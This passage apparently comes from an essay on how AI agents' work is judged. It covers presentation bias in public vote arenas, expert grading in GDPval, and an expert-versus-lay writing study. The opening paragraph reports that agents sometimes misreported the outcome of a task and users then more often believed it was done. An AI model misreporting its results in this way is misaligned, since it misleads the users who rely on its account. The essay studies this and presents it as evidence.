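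The agents' closing messages probably contributed to the mistaken verdicts. Excluding stops that users had requested, users thought the task was done in 55% of the runs where the agent misreported the outcome and 41% of the others. This comparison covers only 205 runs that scored worse than the original request, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Real people might react differently from an AI model playing them. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users based on GPT-5.1 rated the conversation's quality higher than people did, but were slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The 56% could therefore be too low or too high. The fall to 27% is still the most direct evidence for looking at finished work, because the judge and the agent's work were the same both times.

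### Length and bold text in public votes

Individual votes on replies can be unreliable and still produce a good ranking, as long as the errors don't keep favouring the same models. Presentation could cause exactly that kind of error. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for it in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous replies. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula with terms for presentation:

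$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their replies in a feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The researchers measured each difference in standard deviations to make features with different units comparable.

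Replies with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote the reply. The increase was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for varied vocabulary. These effects are small on a single vote, since 11% higher odds turn an even chance into about 52.6%. But some models use bold text in nearly everything they write, so the effect adds up. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

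Length had a stronger association with winning on another site. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths, with no adjustment for quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French platform, suggests one reason: some visitors may judge by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both replies carefully.

A longer answer may also be more complete. If adjusting for presentation removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. For 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, a difference well within chance, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. To separate bias from quality, researchers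 would have to show voters the same content in different layouts.

The correlation of about 0.7 also supports the use of reply ratings. *RSI Arena* reports a similar correlation, 0.73, between ten models' human ratings and their progress on benchmarks. Votes on replies therefore contain information about which models are more capable, which may help a company choose a supplier.

People who grade more carefully may be less impressed by length. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills in role-play, annotators followed detailed criteria and justified every preference. The longer reply won only 51.05% of comparisons. GDPval's graders also have to justify their choices, which may make them less likely to favor length. But the role-play replies were short, so the result doesn't show how much the grading instructions contributed.

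An overall verdict on a large piece of work can differ from ratings of its parts, and presentation may still influence it. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated a human's and an AI's comments on language that demeans disabled people about equally sentence by sentence. When they had to choose an annotator overall, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% the human. The researchers suggest that the AI's comments may have seemed more coherent or better formatted as a set. Small advantages in content may also have added up, since the AI's corrections did better in six of seven surveys.

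### A finished result, an expert judge and a human reference

GDPval differs from a public vote in three ways. Its judges examine finished work instead of a reply, have professional experience, and compare the AI's work with a human's. A developer who could make only one of these changes would want to know which one makes the judgments more accurate.

The drop from 56% to 27% supports examining the result. The French votes offer weaker support for judging more than one exchange. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds in longer conversations. However, visitors chose whether to continue, so those who did may already have been more careful readers.

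The clearest test of how expertise affects judgments comes from creative writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words in which trained writers and AI models imitated 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight people with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated members of the public chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. Both groups made the same kind of comparison, so the main difference between them was their expertise.

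The table shows their judgements of writing quality. "Prompted" means the model received only instructions and examples, and "fine-tuned" means the researchers also trained it on the author's complete works. The percentages for prompted AI are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose prompted AI over the human | About 27% | About 57% |
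| Chose fine-tuned AI over the human | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement on prompted AI (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement on fine-tuned AI (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

With prompted AI, the trained writers and the general readers picked different winners. The trained writers also agreed with each other far more, so they probably shared a standard that the general readers lacked. This doesn't prove that their standard was closer to the outcome. The trained writers are probably the better guide for a publisher who wants to win prizes, though general readers might teach a publisher more about what sells.

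The trained writers' dislike of prompted AI was partly a reaction to its style. The more easily software could identify a text as AI-written, the less likely they were to choose it, and clichés explained some of this effect. Fine-tuning removed many of these stylistic habits, and the trained writers then preferred the AI too. In the related study *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts' judgements of quality shifted towards AI more than three times as far as lay readers' did. Clichés are a defect in a novel, but an expert who dislikes the same habits in a sales forecast may mark down a correct analysis.

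Experts can also judge single replies. *MedArena* (2026) has clinicians choose between models' answers to medical questions, with no finished file to inspect. It also tests whether length, headings, lists and bold text influenced the votes, rather than assuming that medical training leaves people unaffected by presentation.

None of these studies compares the same experts' verdicts on the same work with and without a human reference. A human reference gives a score a fixed meaning, but Patwardhan and colleagues write that they could replace GDPval's human baseline with increasingly strong models as agents improve. The test would then still separate good agents from better ones, but a win would no longer mean that the agent had matched a person.

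It is an open question whether a reference also helps graders find errors. Researchers could test this by giving half of the graders an agent's forecast alone and the other half the same forecast with an analyst's version, then counting how many planted errors each group finds. The analyst's version might help graders notice that the agent left out a region, but it might also lead them to overlook a mistake that appears in both files.

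### What kind of measure a grade is

The strongest claim for grading deliverables is that it measures outcomes, or comes so close that the difference rarely matters. Mazeika and colleagues describe the Remote Labor Index as "grounded in actual economic transactions". If a client paid for a freelancer's floor plan and an agent's plan is just as good, the agent's plan would presumably have been worth as much to the client. Nobody has to define helpfulness or price the plan to make this argument, but the evaluators must be right that the two plans are equally good. The transaction provides no evidence of that, because the client never saw the agent's plan.

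GDPval's experts judge which file is better, as visitors to Chatbot Arena judge which reply is better, and neither group finds out what happens next. Both are stating preferences, but an analyst who recalculates the regional totals before choosing has evidence that a visitor to a chat site doesn't. Expert grades are most like chat ratings where graders only look a file over, and GDPval doesn't report how often its graders recalculate anything.

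The two measures may serve different purposes. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that a score for a whole conversation can give too little weight to the few turns that decide whether the user is satisfied, and can't show which reply was at fault. A developer who learns only that the forecast lost doesn't know whether the agent misunderstood the director's answer about the trade fair or chose a bad method. Ratings of single replies can help find the problem. In *InterMT* (2025), workers rate each turn and then the whole conversation.

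This view is the most plausible of the three, but it leaves open which measure to use when they conflict and a developer can train on only one. The grade should count for more in the case of the pleasant agent with the wrong workbook, because the director wanted the messages only as a means to a correct forecast. But when the agent advised her to wait, the advice itself was the help she received, so the rating of the reply should count for more. A developer who always follows one measure will train the agent to do the wrong thing in one of these cases.

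### Whose verdict should count

The client is the best judge of what the job was. In one run by Li and colleagues, a simulated user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The answer met three of the four criteria, but the user gave it 2 out of 5 and complained about the list of options. An expert on nutrition or prices couldn't overrule that complaint, because the user knows whether they wanted a list of options.

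Clients are worse at judging whether the work is correct, as with the customers who couldn't see the database. Experts can judge this better, but they may have a stake in the result. GDPval's graders compare work by people in their own occupation with work by an AI that might do some of their work instead. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' writing study, the expert readers had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own. Hiding which text is the AI's reduces this problem only if the experts can't recognise it.

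The Remote Labor Index's imaginary "reasonable client" is an attempt to combine the two, but no actual client takes part.

One way to settle disagreements between clients and experts is to ask what the client would say if she knew what the expert found. The director may be delighted with her forecast until an analyst shows her the returned goods, and her second opinion is the better guide to how much the agent helped. But if the analyst's only complaint is that the memo is too informal, the director may reasonably ignore it. The simulated users who changed their minds after seeing the website were giving this kind of informed opinion. An evaluation could do the same with real clients by showing them the experts' comments and asking whether they would still accept the work.

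Even an informed client's satisfaction shows only how well the work served her. If a forecast is too low, the company may cut warehouse shifts, and workers who never requested the forecast would lose pay. The director might still be satisfied because the company saved money. GDPval partly accounts for other people, since its category for catastrophic files includes insulting a customer and suggesting actions that would cause physical harm, but experts made these judgements on behalf of the people affected.

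Staff schedules, benefit decisions and medical instructions often affect people other than the person who orders them. Evaluators could ask a few of those people to review the files for harm, separately from the experts' grade, so that a high average for quality can't cancel out an objection from someone the work would hurt. This review matters less for most spreadsheets, which affect few people, and asking everyone affected would be impractical.
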